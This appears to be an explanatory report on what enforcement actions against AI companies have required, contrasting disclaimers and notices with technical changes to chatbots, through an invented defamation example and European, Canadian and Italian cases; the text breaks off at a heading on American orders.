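# When AI enforcement actions end in disclaimers instead of changes to system behaviour

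## What can an enforcement action require an AI company to change?

An enforcement action is a proceeding in which a regulator, an attorney general or a court enforces the law against a company. AI companies have faced such actions over chatbots that made up facts about people, models built on unlawfully collected data, software that discriminated, and image generators that digitally undressed real people. Some cases end in a fine, and many end in a *remedy*, which here means anything besides paying a fine that the company must do, or agrees to do, to close the case.

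An enforcement action can impose a *notice remedy*, which changes only what the company tells its users, for instance through a disclaimer, a privacy notice or an information campaign. It can also impose a *technical remedy*, which changes the system itself: its training data, model, filters, features or availability.

An invented case illustrates the differences. Erik Brandt is an accountant who has never been charged with a crime but once testified in an embezzlement trial. When someone asks a chatbot who he is, it answers that he served two years in prison for embezzlement.

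When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, the answer described him as a man who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The story included his real home town and the real number and gender of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), the privacy group noyb's announcement of its complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority.

### The layers of a deployed system

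A chatbot's maker can change one part of it without changing the others. EU law distinguishes the model from the system. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board that unites Europe's national privacy regulators, repeats the EU AI Act's point that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

The system is built on training data, the text and images from which the model learns. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished model has no entry for Brandt that an engineer could correct. According to the EDPB, models usually contain parameters that represent probabilistic relationships rather than records that can be isolated, although personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters and reappear in answers.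 The sentence about Brandt's prison term may never have appeared in any document. A language model predicts likely next words, and in the news reports it learned from, Brandt's name appeared close to mentions of a courtroom and the word "embezzlement".

The company surrounds the model with more conventional software. An *output filter* blocks or alters requests or answers without changing the model. Many chatbots also have a search component, which fetches web pages and passes them to the model with the question. The next layer is the interface, which consists of the chat window and its features. The outermost layer is the contract and the notices: the terms of use, the privacy policy and the small print under the chat window.

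All these parts together produce *system behaviour*, which is what the deployed system outputs or decides for a given range of inputs, as measured by a test. In Brandt's case, a tester would ask the system who he is a few hundred times, in varied wordings, and count the answers that call him a criminal. Asking once proves little, because the same system can answer the same question differently on different days.

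### What each remedy would do to the next answer

A disclaimer adds a warning beneath the answer about Brandt but doesn't change the answer. ChatGPT already had one when noyb complained, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". The warning may lead a careful reader to check, but it doesn't help them identify the false answer, because the same warning appears under true ones.

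A *terms change* rewrites the contract or usage policy but leaves the system unchanged. The company might forbid users from asking about private individuals or relying on the chatbot to choose an accountant. The chatbot still falsely says that Brandt was sent to prison, but the company can now argue that whoever asked the question or believed the answer is at fault.

An *opt-out* is a form or setting that lets a person object to the use of their data where use is the default. Its effect depends almost entirely on timing. The EDPB suggests lists on which people can object before a company collects their data from websites. If Brandt had signed such a list early enough, the model might never have been trained on his name. If he signs after training, the model's weights and its answer stay the same until the company retrains the model or intervenes in some other way. A model that has learned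 nothing about him can still generate false claims about him.

An output filter changes the system's behaviour, but imprecisely. Suppose the company blocks every answer that contains the name Erik Brandt. This removes the false claim that he was convicted, but also the true statements that he was a witness and runs an accounting practice, along with every answer that names another Erik Brandt. A narrower filter that blocks the name only where it appears with "embezzlement" would still remove the true sentence about his evidence at the trial, but would allow "he stole from his employer". With either filter, the model would still tend to generate the false claim. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in an earlier dispute with noyb over a public figure's date of birth, arguing that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb objects that the GDPR, the EU's data protection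 law, covers false data inside the system as well as false data that users see.

The company can also change the information the model receives when it answers. After the Holmen incident, OpenAI had ChatGPT search the web for questions about people, without any order from an authority, and the murder story stopped appearing. noyb warns that the false information may still be in the model. Web search alone also doesn't stop a model from making things up. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) concerned Google's AI Overviews, summaries that a model writes from web pages and that appear with the search results. The overviews described two publishing companies as known for dubious business practices and linked them to firms they had nothing to do with. The judges found that none of the pages Google cited made that link.

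A deeper change is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order this for ChatGPT. In Brandt's case, the company would train the model on corrected answers until the false one stopped appearing in tests. This remedy comes closest to what he wants, which is a chatbot that can still talk about him and gets it right. Its success depends on whether the correction holds for questions worded in ways that nobody tested.

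*Feature removal* takes out one function and leaves the rest of the product running. A chatbot maker could switch off questions about private individuals, or a search engine could drop the AI summary. Anyone searching for Brandt would then find ordinary links, perhaps including the report of the trial in which he testified. The Munich judges did not order this, but they saw little hardship in doing without the summaries because links alone already make the internet usable.

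A *performance target* is a threshold on a stated metric that an order requires the system to meet, as in the US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. The company chooses which layer to change. An order against the chatbot might allow one false accusation of crime in every 10,000 answers about private people. The company could meet that target with filters, fine-tuning or both, and Brandt would probably receive either a correct answer or a refusal. But a target like this limits only the average rate. A chatbot that answers a million such questions a day could make a hundred false accusations daily and still meet the target, even if all hundred were about Brandt.

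*Model deletion*, which US lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement, is an order to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, imposed it on the photo app company Everalbum. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected user data, and gave the company ninety days to comply. Deletion would end the old model's answers about Brandt, but the remedy addresses how a company got its data, and the model made up Brandt's conviction. If the company trains a replacement in the same way on lawfully acquired news reports, the new model may well describe Brandt, a witness, as a convict again.

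A *market ban* stops the entire service in a territory. Brandt's neighbours would get no answer from the chatbot, but users abroad would still get the old one.

### The legal routes to a remedy

The law an authority acts under determines which of these remedies it can impose. Data protection authorities have the widest formal choice. Article 58(2) of the GDPR, in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets them warn or reprimand a company, order it to bring its data processing into compliance "in a specified manner and within a specified period", order the correction or erasure of data, and restrict or ban the processing. They can add a fine to any of these or impose one instead.

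The EDPB interprets these powers as extending to the model. An authority may order a company to erase part of an unlawfully processed dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider the gravity of the infringement, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would be enough. So an authority that settles for a new privacy notice usually had other options.

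Consumer authorities in some countries can close a case without finding a violation if the company offers *commitments*, which are promises that the authority makes binding. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) did this when three chatbot providers promised clearer warnings about false output.

The American counterpart is the *consent order*, an enforceable order that a company negotiates with an agency to settle a case. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the company signs without admitting liability, and the agency normally publishes the proposed order for thirty days of public comment before deciding whether to make it final. If the company later violates the final order, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation and issue further injunctions.

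The terms of a consent order are largely negotiated, and *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies negotiate them badly. It argues that a typical FTC order requires the company to set up a privacy or security programme with internal monitoring, but changes little about the products consumers use. The paper proposes that Congress give agencies express power to order redesign at every layer, from manipulative interface features down to the model. The proposal is based on product recalls, in which the company proposes a repair and the agency can reject it and ultimately take the product off the market. In the paper's view, the FTC arguably already has the power to order redesign, but there is little legal authority confirming it.

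Courts can also act at the request of the injured party. The Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg), in its *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), barred xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, from repeating a claim that the campaign group Campact receives federal money. The Munich judges also prohibited specific statements about the two publishers. Both courts threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and would set the exact amount after a violation occurred. Dutch courts instead set the amount in advance, as a *penalty payment* for each day or instance of non-compliance.

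Neither German order prescribes which layer of the system must change. Google may filter the output, fine-tune the model or drop the summary, as long as the listed statements do not reappear. This gives the claimant a result without requiring judges to make engineering decisions, but the remedy is narrow. An injunction of this type would protect Brandt from the embezzlement story, but not other people about whom the chatbot invents crimes.

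### Compliance, behaviour and harm

When someone says a company "fixed the problem", they may mean that the company did what the order required, that the system now behaves differently, or that people suffer less, and it is easy to miss which. If an authority orders a disclaimer and the company displays it on time, the company has fully complied, but the system's answer about Brandt is unchanged.

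In January 2022 Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the models in question. Mintz takes the report to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is good evidence of compliance, although the company wrote it, but it is not evidence of how the company's later products behaved, which only a test of those products could establish.

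An order can make compliance depend on how an AI system behaves, so that installing a filter is not enough unless the filter works. In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court heard a case about sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok on the social network X. X and xAI pointed to the safeguards they had installed. The claimant, a Dutch centre against online abuse called Offlimits, produced screenshots showing that Grok still made such images, and the court held that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective. Golunova (2026) reports in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court banned the images and barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people can misuse it to make them. The penalty payment is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

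A system's behaviour can also change without an order, as it did for Holmen, but the change may not last. Google told the Munich court that there was no risk of repetition because the disputed summaries no longer appeared. The judges disagreed because Google had given no binding undertaking backed by a penalty and, even by Google's own account, nobody could reliably rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again.

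Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. If a client read in March that Brandt had been to prison and took the work elsewhere, a filter installed in June does not bring the client back. Harm might also fall without any change in behaviour if readers distrust what they read. Google made a similar argument in Munich, saying that informed users know they should check AI output against the links. Munich Regional Court I answered that being able to refute a statement through further research does not generally excuse it, and that a summary would lose much of its use if readers had to check every link. But the judges also noted that the overview itself gave no hint of being unreliable, which leaves some room to argue that a prominent warning would have counted somewhat in Google's favour. Testing the chatbot cannot show whether warnings protect people like Brandt, because that depends on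 how readers respond to them.

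## What did data protection cases against AI companies end in?

Data protection authorities were among the first regulators to act against chatbots, and several began by shutting a service down. Most shutdowns ended within weeks or months, once the company rewrote its privacy notice, added a form for objecting to training and, in some cases, introduced age checks. The best-documented case is Italy's against OpenAI, which ran for three years.

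### How ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' billing details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), soon extended its inquiry into the bug to the whole service, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had not properly told people that it trained its models on their data, had shown no legal basis for the training, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also made untrue statements about people. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took the chatbot offline there.

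On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. Three required it to inform people, through a privacy notice that also covered those who had never used ChatGPT, a link to the notice before sign-up, and a campaign in the Italian mass media. Two required forms for objecting to training, one for users and one for non-users. OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on either their consent or its own "legitimate interest", a ground that allows processing without consent if the company's interest outweighs those of the people concerned. Two more conditions dealt with children's access. The last required a tool for correcting false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or for erasing the data where correction was technically impossible.

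Only that last condition directly addressed what the chatbot told people, and OpenAI did the least about it. On 28 April the company reported that it had met the first seven conditions. It said it was still researching correction, and that people could meanwhile email or fill in the objection form. ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

The age checks went further. OpenAI first asked new users for their date of birth, turned away anyone under 13 and asked older teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed. A child could get past this by entering an earlier birth year. In September 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that it would hand the task to Yoti, an age verification company that can read a user's age from an identity document or estimate it from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. This was a technical remedy because it changed who could use the system, but it did not change the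 answers adults received.

OpenAI named legitimate interest as its legal basis, which changed nothing in the software, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, stayed in service. Not everything on the list was new. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to refuse training on their conversations since the launch in November 2022, at first by writing to customer support and from February 2023 through an online form. The Garante's intervention made objecting easier and extended the option to people who did not use ChatGPT. But the age gate clearly followed from the order, because OpenAI had no age check until 30 March 2023.

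### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante's final decision, dated 2 November 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million. It imposed €9 million for the missing legal basis, the poor privacy notices and the lack of age checks, and €320,000 for failing to report the March 2023 bug to the Garante. The other €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for mishandling the information campaign. OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers on a single day, given one of them an interview with its chief technology officer, published a web page and proposed a video. The Garante had not approved any of this in advance, and it thought the effort far too small to reach the millions of Italians whose data might be in the training set. It therefore ordered another campaign, lasting six months, on radio, on television, in newspapers and on the internet.

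Italy's data protection authority imposed no new measures on the model, saying it had already ordered the corrective measures in April 2023. It counted OpenAI's new notices, age gate and limits on personal data in training as grounds for leniency.

The Garante considered the charge that ChatGPT produced false personal data far from resolved. It classed the violation as continuing because OpenAI was still working on accuracy. That classification meant the Garante could no longer decide the charge, under a rule that later undid the rest of the decision.

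Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes personal data across EU borders answers to a single lead authority, the one in the country of its main or only EU establishment. If it has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act against it separately. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. Italy's Garante had opened its sanction proceedings three weeks earlier. It decided to handle the violations it regarded as finished before February 2024 itself and to refer the continuing ones, including false output, to the DPC.

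On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to the Irish authority. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an establishment during a case, so the judge treated a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion as an authoritative guide. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. The Garante's final decision came almost nine months after Ireland had become the lead authority.

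The Garante had pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing violations. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that long-running violations come up more often because a company has more time to move while they last. She added that if competence depended on whether a violation was over, a court would have to examine the merits to find out which authority was allowed to examine them. The exceptions for purely local cases and urgent measures did not apply.

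This was the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The court did not consider the other nine and made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law. It annulled the fine and the order to run a second media campaign. It had suspended both in 2025 while the case was pending, so OpenAI neither paid the fine nor ran the campaign. OpenAI did not challenge the April 2023 conditions.

When the court's reasoning became public on 28 May 2026, lawyers disagreed about what would happen to the violations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take them up, because the case file "merely changes hands". Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026). They argue that a lead authority gets its competence from the company's establishment, and that OpenAI had no Irish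 establishment, for GDPR purposes, when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, no authority in Europe can now punish OpenAI's conduct at the launch. A company facing investigations in a dozen countries could also escape all of them by having a subsidiary recognised shortly before the first fine. The objection is serious because the judge did not explain how Ireland would acquire power over conduct that ended before February 2024, but only a higher court could settle it.

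The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

### Ireland's agreements with Meta and X

The DPC is the lead authority for many large American technology companies, and in 2024 it used that position to interrupt the training of two models without fining anyone. Meta had announced that it would train language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause the plan across the EU. The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common European position on AI models, which became Opinion 28/2024.

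Meta began training in May 2025, almost a year later. By then it had added clearer notices, a better objection form, and technical safeguards that removed identifying details from the training data and filtered the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) concludes that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. That is fair for the safeguards, but the core of the plan survived, because Meta still trains on the public posts of European adults unless they object. The DPC's supervision also covered how well the safeguards worked, though it told Meta to do the evaluation itself and report back in October 2025.

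In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using its European users' public posts to train Grok. It was the first time a lead authority had used this power against an AI system. The case ended in September, when X gave a permanent undertaking not to train Grok on the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024.

This outcome was stricter than Meta's because it took data out of training whether or not users had objected. But it covered only three months of posts and did not settle whether X could lawfully train on other posts. The DPC later opened a full inquiry into the use of European users' public posts to train Grok, as Quinn reports in *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI ‘Data Grab’*. In February 2026 it opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

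### Other services that authorities switched off

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted against the same Meta plan on 2 July 2024. It suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed training on users' posts and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta did not comply. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, to offer a simpler objection form, including for people without an account, and to leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. The result was much the same as in Ireland but took two months instead of eleven, and the main change to the training data was the exclusion of minors.

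DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, responded very differently to two regulators in early 2025. In South Korea, it withdrew its app from app stores in February after the privacy regulator raised concerns, though people who had already installed the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to another company in China without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped doing this, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of training on their prompts. Downloads resumed at the end of April. The case did not concern the chatbot's answers.

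DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and that ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. DeepSeek offered much the same product in Korea, but the Korean case went differently because the company was willing to negotiate there. This suggests that a lasting ban is mostly a penalty for refusing to deal with the regulator.

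The Garante's first case of this kind was against Replika, an app that lets users chat with an artificial companion. In February 2023, two months before it set conditions for ChatGPT, the authority ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, mainly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka introduced age checks. In April 2025 the Garante fined it €5 million for violations dating from the time of the block and found that the age checks were still defective. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. This is one of the few cases in which an authority went back to check whether a promised safeguard worked.

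In July 2026, the Garante fined Character.AI, a similar service on which users talk to invented characters, €158,000. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the authority had found gaps in the privacy notice, a late risk assessment and weaknesses in the protection of minors. All but the last of these failings concern documents.

### False statements about named people

In most of these cases the authorities asked how a company had obtained data and what it had told people. Some individuals complained about the chatbots' answers. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography. noyb filed its complaint in Austria in April 2024 over the public figure's date of birth, and its complaint in Norway in 2025 over the Holmen murder story.

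These cases relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle. Personal data must be accurate, and a company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purposes for which it processes them. OpenAI's defence drew on the reference to purposes. It told the Garante that it had warned users from the start, through pop-ups, help pages and other notices, that ChatGPT was not a reliable source of facts. It also said that no language model could be 100% accurate, and that it was improving accuracy to make the product more useful, not because anyone should depend on its answers.

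OpenAI also described technical measures, including removing some unreliable websites from the training data and training its models to refuse requests for private information about people. It said it would correct reported errors where possible, for instance by fine-tuning, and otherwise keep the information out of the answers. But in the date-of-birth dispute, OpenAI said it could only block the data, which suggests that correction was less available in practice than it implied in its submission to the Garante.

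The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT, and in May 2024 the taskforce published its preliminary views. It accepted part of OpenAI's argument, agreeing that the company processes data to train a model, not necessarily to supply accurate information, and that a probabilistic system will sometimes make things up. But it said users are likely to take the answers as accurate whatever the purpose of the processing, so OpenAI has to explain clearly how the answers are produced and how unreliable they can be.

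The taskforce placed this duty under a different principle, transparency. It found that warnings help people avoid misreading the output but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. This is the clearest statement by European regulators that a disclaimer does not excuse a false answer. Its practical effect is limited, because the taskforce could not bind the national authorities and did not say how many errors would be acceptable or what OpenAI would have to do about the rest.

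No authority has yet issued an order based on the taskforce's statement. The Garante quoted the taskforce at length, then referred the accuracy charge to Ireland. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 no other European authority had issued a decision against OpenAI over ChatGPT. No ruling on Olejnik's complaint or either of noyb's appears to have been published since. The Forum suggests that the one-stop-shop may have absorbed or paused several national investigations.

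One complaint that was resolved amicably in Ireland concerned access to data rather than a false answer. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model. Unhappy with the response, they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data have no index of people. It said it could search the data for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find every passage about a person. It said it had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

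OpenAI then promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on the content of their account. The promise did not cover existing models, and a filter that depends on identifiers like an email address would miss any web page that mentions the person only by name. In the last message on record, from October 2024, the complainant was still dissatisfied. The DPC asked the complainant to get in touch if OpenAI's further reply had not settled the matter, heard nothing, and declared the complaint fully resolved in May 2025.

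### Canada's findings on ChatGPT

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the fullest public assessment of ChatGPT so far, based on an investigation they had begun in 2023. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had collected far more personal data from the web than it needed to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data included material from discussion forums and social media, such as people's political views, health problems and false claims about one another. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan offices found that OpenAI had no valid consent to collect it. People who posted on a public website before ChatGPT existed could not reasonably have expected their words to be used to train it.

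The same three offices found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules, though on a narrower basis in British Columbia, where the law is more limited on this point. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never assessed how accurate they were about people. In their own tests, the investigators found that the warnings about errors were not prominent and did not specifically mention personal information. ChatGPT did not consistently tell users to check facts and often gave them no way to do so, because GPT-3.5 showed no sources and GPT-4 showed them only sometimes.

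The Canadian offices gave warnings more legal weight than the EDPB taskforce did. They reasoned that users must understand how accurate the information is to judge whether it is good enough for their purpose. On that reasoning, clearer warnings and reliable links to sources would largely cure the breach, even if ChatGPT made as many false statements as before. The missing accuracy tests and the excessive data collection are harder to cure with a notice.

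OpenAI's commitments were similar. Dataconomy reports that the company undertook to simplify its data export tools within six months and to explain how users can contest the accuracy of an answer. It would also confirm to the commissioners that it could not use retired datasets in further development, and add measures to stop its models from sharing information about the underage relatives of public figures. The last of these is a change in system behaviour, and an outsider could test it by asking about such children and counting the answers that reveal something. For other people, the reported commitment on accuracy was only to explain better how to contest an answer.

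### Did engagement without sanctions work?

The Cross-Border Data Forum makes the best case for the regulators. It concedes that formal enforcement has achieved little, but argues that pressure alone changed products used by hundreds of millions of people. Within weeks of the Italian block, ChatGPT had a proper privacy notice, an opt-out and age checks. Meta was delayed by almost a year and came back with filters, and X stopped using the disputed posts. The investigations also helped persuade OpenAI and other companies to set up European offices that regulators could deal with. The Forum argues that none of this "would have happened on a voluntary basis".

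In the Italian case, the Garante's order probably sped up some changes that OpenAI would have made anyway. OpenAI was already offering users an opt-out form in February 2023, and it incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the order. It told the Garante that it had been preparing the subsidiary before the March bug. The order can be credited more fully with the age checks and with the notices and forms for people who had never used ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no comparable arrangements before.

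The Forum's tally of "one fine, zero survivors" covers only decisions about the launch of ChatGPT. Italy's fine against Luka came before the annulment, and the one against Character.AI came after it, so fines for generative AI have not disappeared from Europe.

The authorities largely left models already in service alone. No authority in these cases ordered OpenAI, Meta or X to delete or retrain a model, even where it had found that the company lacked a legal basis or valid consent for the training. The opt-outs did not change those models either. The exceptions, such as Meta's output filter and the Canadian commitment on children, came from agreements in which the company chose or accepted a particular safeguard.

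OpenAI's models did change during these years. The Garante noted that, after its April 2023 order, the company had introduced some measures to reduce the effects of inaccurate answers. But the regulator relied on OpenAI's account and did not compare error rates before and after. OpenAI also acknowledged having a commercial reason to make fewer mistakes, so the improvement cannot simply be attributed to the order.

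The blocks had a more certain effect, because a chatbot can't give users false information while it is offline. They also gave regulators their bargaining power. Regulators in Italy, Brazil and South Korea gave up that power in exchange for notices, forms and limits on data handling, before anyone had shown that the systems' answers had become more accurate.

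## What did consumer protection cases against AI companies end in?

Consumer protection law requires companies to treat customers fairly and describe their products truthfully. A company that has oversold an unreliable AI product can therefore resolve the charge by making the product more reliable or by describing it more honestly. The best-documented cases since 2024, from Italy and the United States, mostly ended with companies describing their products more honestly.

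### Italy's cases over hallucinations

In 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law and is separate from the Garante, opened cases against three chatbot providers: DeepSeek, the French company Mistral AI, which makes Le Chat, and the Turkish company ScaleUp. ScaleUp's app, NOVA AI, gives users access to other companies' models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

AGCM accused the companies of failing to tell users clearly enough that their chatbots hallucinate, meaning that they sometimes give inaccurate, misleading or invented information. It did not accuse them of producing false statements. DeepSeek displayed a warning under its chat box, but according to AGCM (2025) it read "Generated by AI, for reference only" and stayed in English even when the user wrote in Italian. Mistral showed no warning in the chat window when AGCM checked in April 2025. NOVA AI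 had none in its free web chat, its first screens or its terms.

AGCM closed all three cases by accepting the companies' commitments, without finding an infringement. It accepted DeepSeek's on 16 December 2025 and, according to AGCM (2026), Mistral's on 17 February 2026. The exact commitments are in DeepSeek's *Formulario Impegni* (2025), Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* and ScaleUp's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*. The table gives the warnings in English translation. Deadlines run from the date AGCM accepted the commitments.

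| Chatbot | Warning next to the chat box | Where else a warning appears | Who sees it in Italian | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | On the sign-up page, and inside answers on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance | Anyone who writes to the chatbot in Italian | 90 days |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Web: "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers." App: "Possible errors in answers." | At the top of the terms of service | Anyone whose browser or app is set to Italian | One day for the web, one week for the app |
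| NOVA AI (ScaleUp) | "AI answers may not be accurate", with advice to check them | On the sign-up page | Anyone with an Italian IP address | 60 days |

Each company also promised to offer its terms in Italian and to link to them from the warning. Mistral had four months to translate the rest of its website. ScaleUp had to explain more clearly which models its subscriptions include and what it means by "unlimited" use.

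Under the language rules, an Italian in Rome whose browser is set to English will see Mistral's warning in English, even while chatting in Italian, but would see DeepSeek's in Italian. Mistral had considered using the language of the conversation, but argued that this would involve processing more personal data than necessary and that the interface would keep changing for people who write in several languages.

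AGCM considered DeepSeek's new banner effective partly because of its wording, which includes the word "always" and openly mentions inaccuracies, and partly because of its font, colour and link to the terms. AGCM cited no test of the banner on users in its decision.

Mistral AI and ScaleUp both argued that users already knew about hallucinations. Mistral said it was common knowledge that every AI model can produce them, and ScaleUp said that people who choose an app combining several models understand the technology better than the average ChatGPT user. AGCM still accepted warnings as the remedy. If the companies were right, the new banners mostly give users information they already had.

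AGCM's decision to accept Mistral's commitments changed little of what users saw. Mistral had added a warning to its website in July 2025 and to its app in September, during the investigation. By December it had carried out every commitment it was offering except translating its website. The decision mainly made these steps permanent obligations.

ScaleUp's commitments also change its terms. The Italian version forbids using NOVA AI for "commercial, medical, legal, or other critical purposes" and puts the risk on users who do so anyway. ScaleUp had introduced this clause in English on 1 October 2025, days after AGCM published notice of the case. NOVA AI can still answer a medical question, but a user who relies on the answer breaks the contract.

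AGCM can fine a company between €10,000 and €10 million for failing to carry out its commitments. It can also reopen the case and, after repeated breaches, suspend the company's business for up to thirty days. The commitments have no end date but, apart from some of DeepSeek's, they cover only what the companies tell users.

### DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations

DeepSeek was the only company that also promised to work on its models. AGCM describes this as a "technological investment aimed at mitigating and reducing the problem at its root". It adds that nobody can entirely eliminate hallucinations with current technology.

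The plan has three stages. Before training, DeepSeek filters low-quality material out of the data. It then fine-tunes the model on specially written questions and answers, and trains it with a second model, called a reward model, that gives lower scores to answers containing invented content. Once the chatbot is in service, a web search function supplies current information and prioritizes authoritative sources.

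DeepSeek's commitment contains no metric, baseline or test. It lists four types of hallucination (search, rewriting, legal and behavioural) without defining them. DeepSeek says the reward model brings "a significant reduction" in the hallucination rate, but gives no rate from before or after. The company only has to file a report showing that it has implemented the measures.

Much of the plan also describes work that DeepSeek had already done. DeepSeek wrote that it "has built" the question-and-answer pairs, "has optimised" the reward model and "has equipped" the chatbot with web search, but AGCM's decision puts the same steps in the future tense. Elsewhere in the decision, AGCM pointed out that the search function was an existing button that users had to switch on.

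AGCM came closest to stating a goal when it wrote that DeepSeek would reduce the quantity of hallucinations "on average in absolute value". This could mean a lower error rate or fewer errors in total, and AGCM did not specify which in its decision. A company could achieve the first without the second. If a chatbot gives a million answers a month and 5% contain a hallucination, that is 50,000 answers. If the company cuts the rate to 4% while use doubles, the monthly total rises to 80,000.

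The promise is still legally binding, and the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) could penalise DeepSeek if the company did none of the work. It would be much harder to penalise DeepSeek if it did the work but the chatbot became no more accurate. AGCM had little reason to press for more, because it considered the warnings and translations enough on their own to answer the charge. On 30 April 2026, AGCM announced that the companies had added permanent warnings. The only thing it reported about DeepSeek's models was that the company had agreed to invest.

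ScaleUp cited the DeepSeek decision as a precedent and argued that AGCM would be consistent in accepting ScaleUp's offer too. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the decision imposes no direct obligations on other providers. But they could see from it what AGCM would accept, and neither Mistral nor ScaleUp matched DeepSeek's technical promise. ScaleUp had a practical reason, since it does not train the models behind its app, but Mistral does train its own.

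DeepSeek negotiated the wording of an Italian banner with AGCM while the Garante's ban was still in force. The company had withdrawn its app from Italian stores in January 2025, but the chatbot was still answering questions in Italian when AGCM tried it on 10 December.

AGCom, the Italian communications regulator, refused to give an opinion on the case, claiming that a chatbot works like a search engine and falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces in Italy. AGCM tested the chatbot to rebut this claim, not to measure its accuracy. It asked "how are you?" and for an explanation of Pythagoras's theorem, and used the answers to show that a chatbot often responds without searching for anything. AGCom reserved the right to bring its own case, so the commitments may not end enforcement against these services.

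### American orders about accuracy claims

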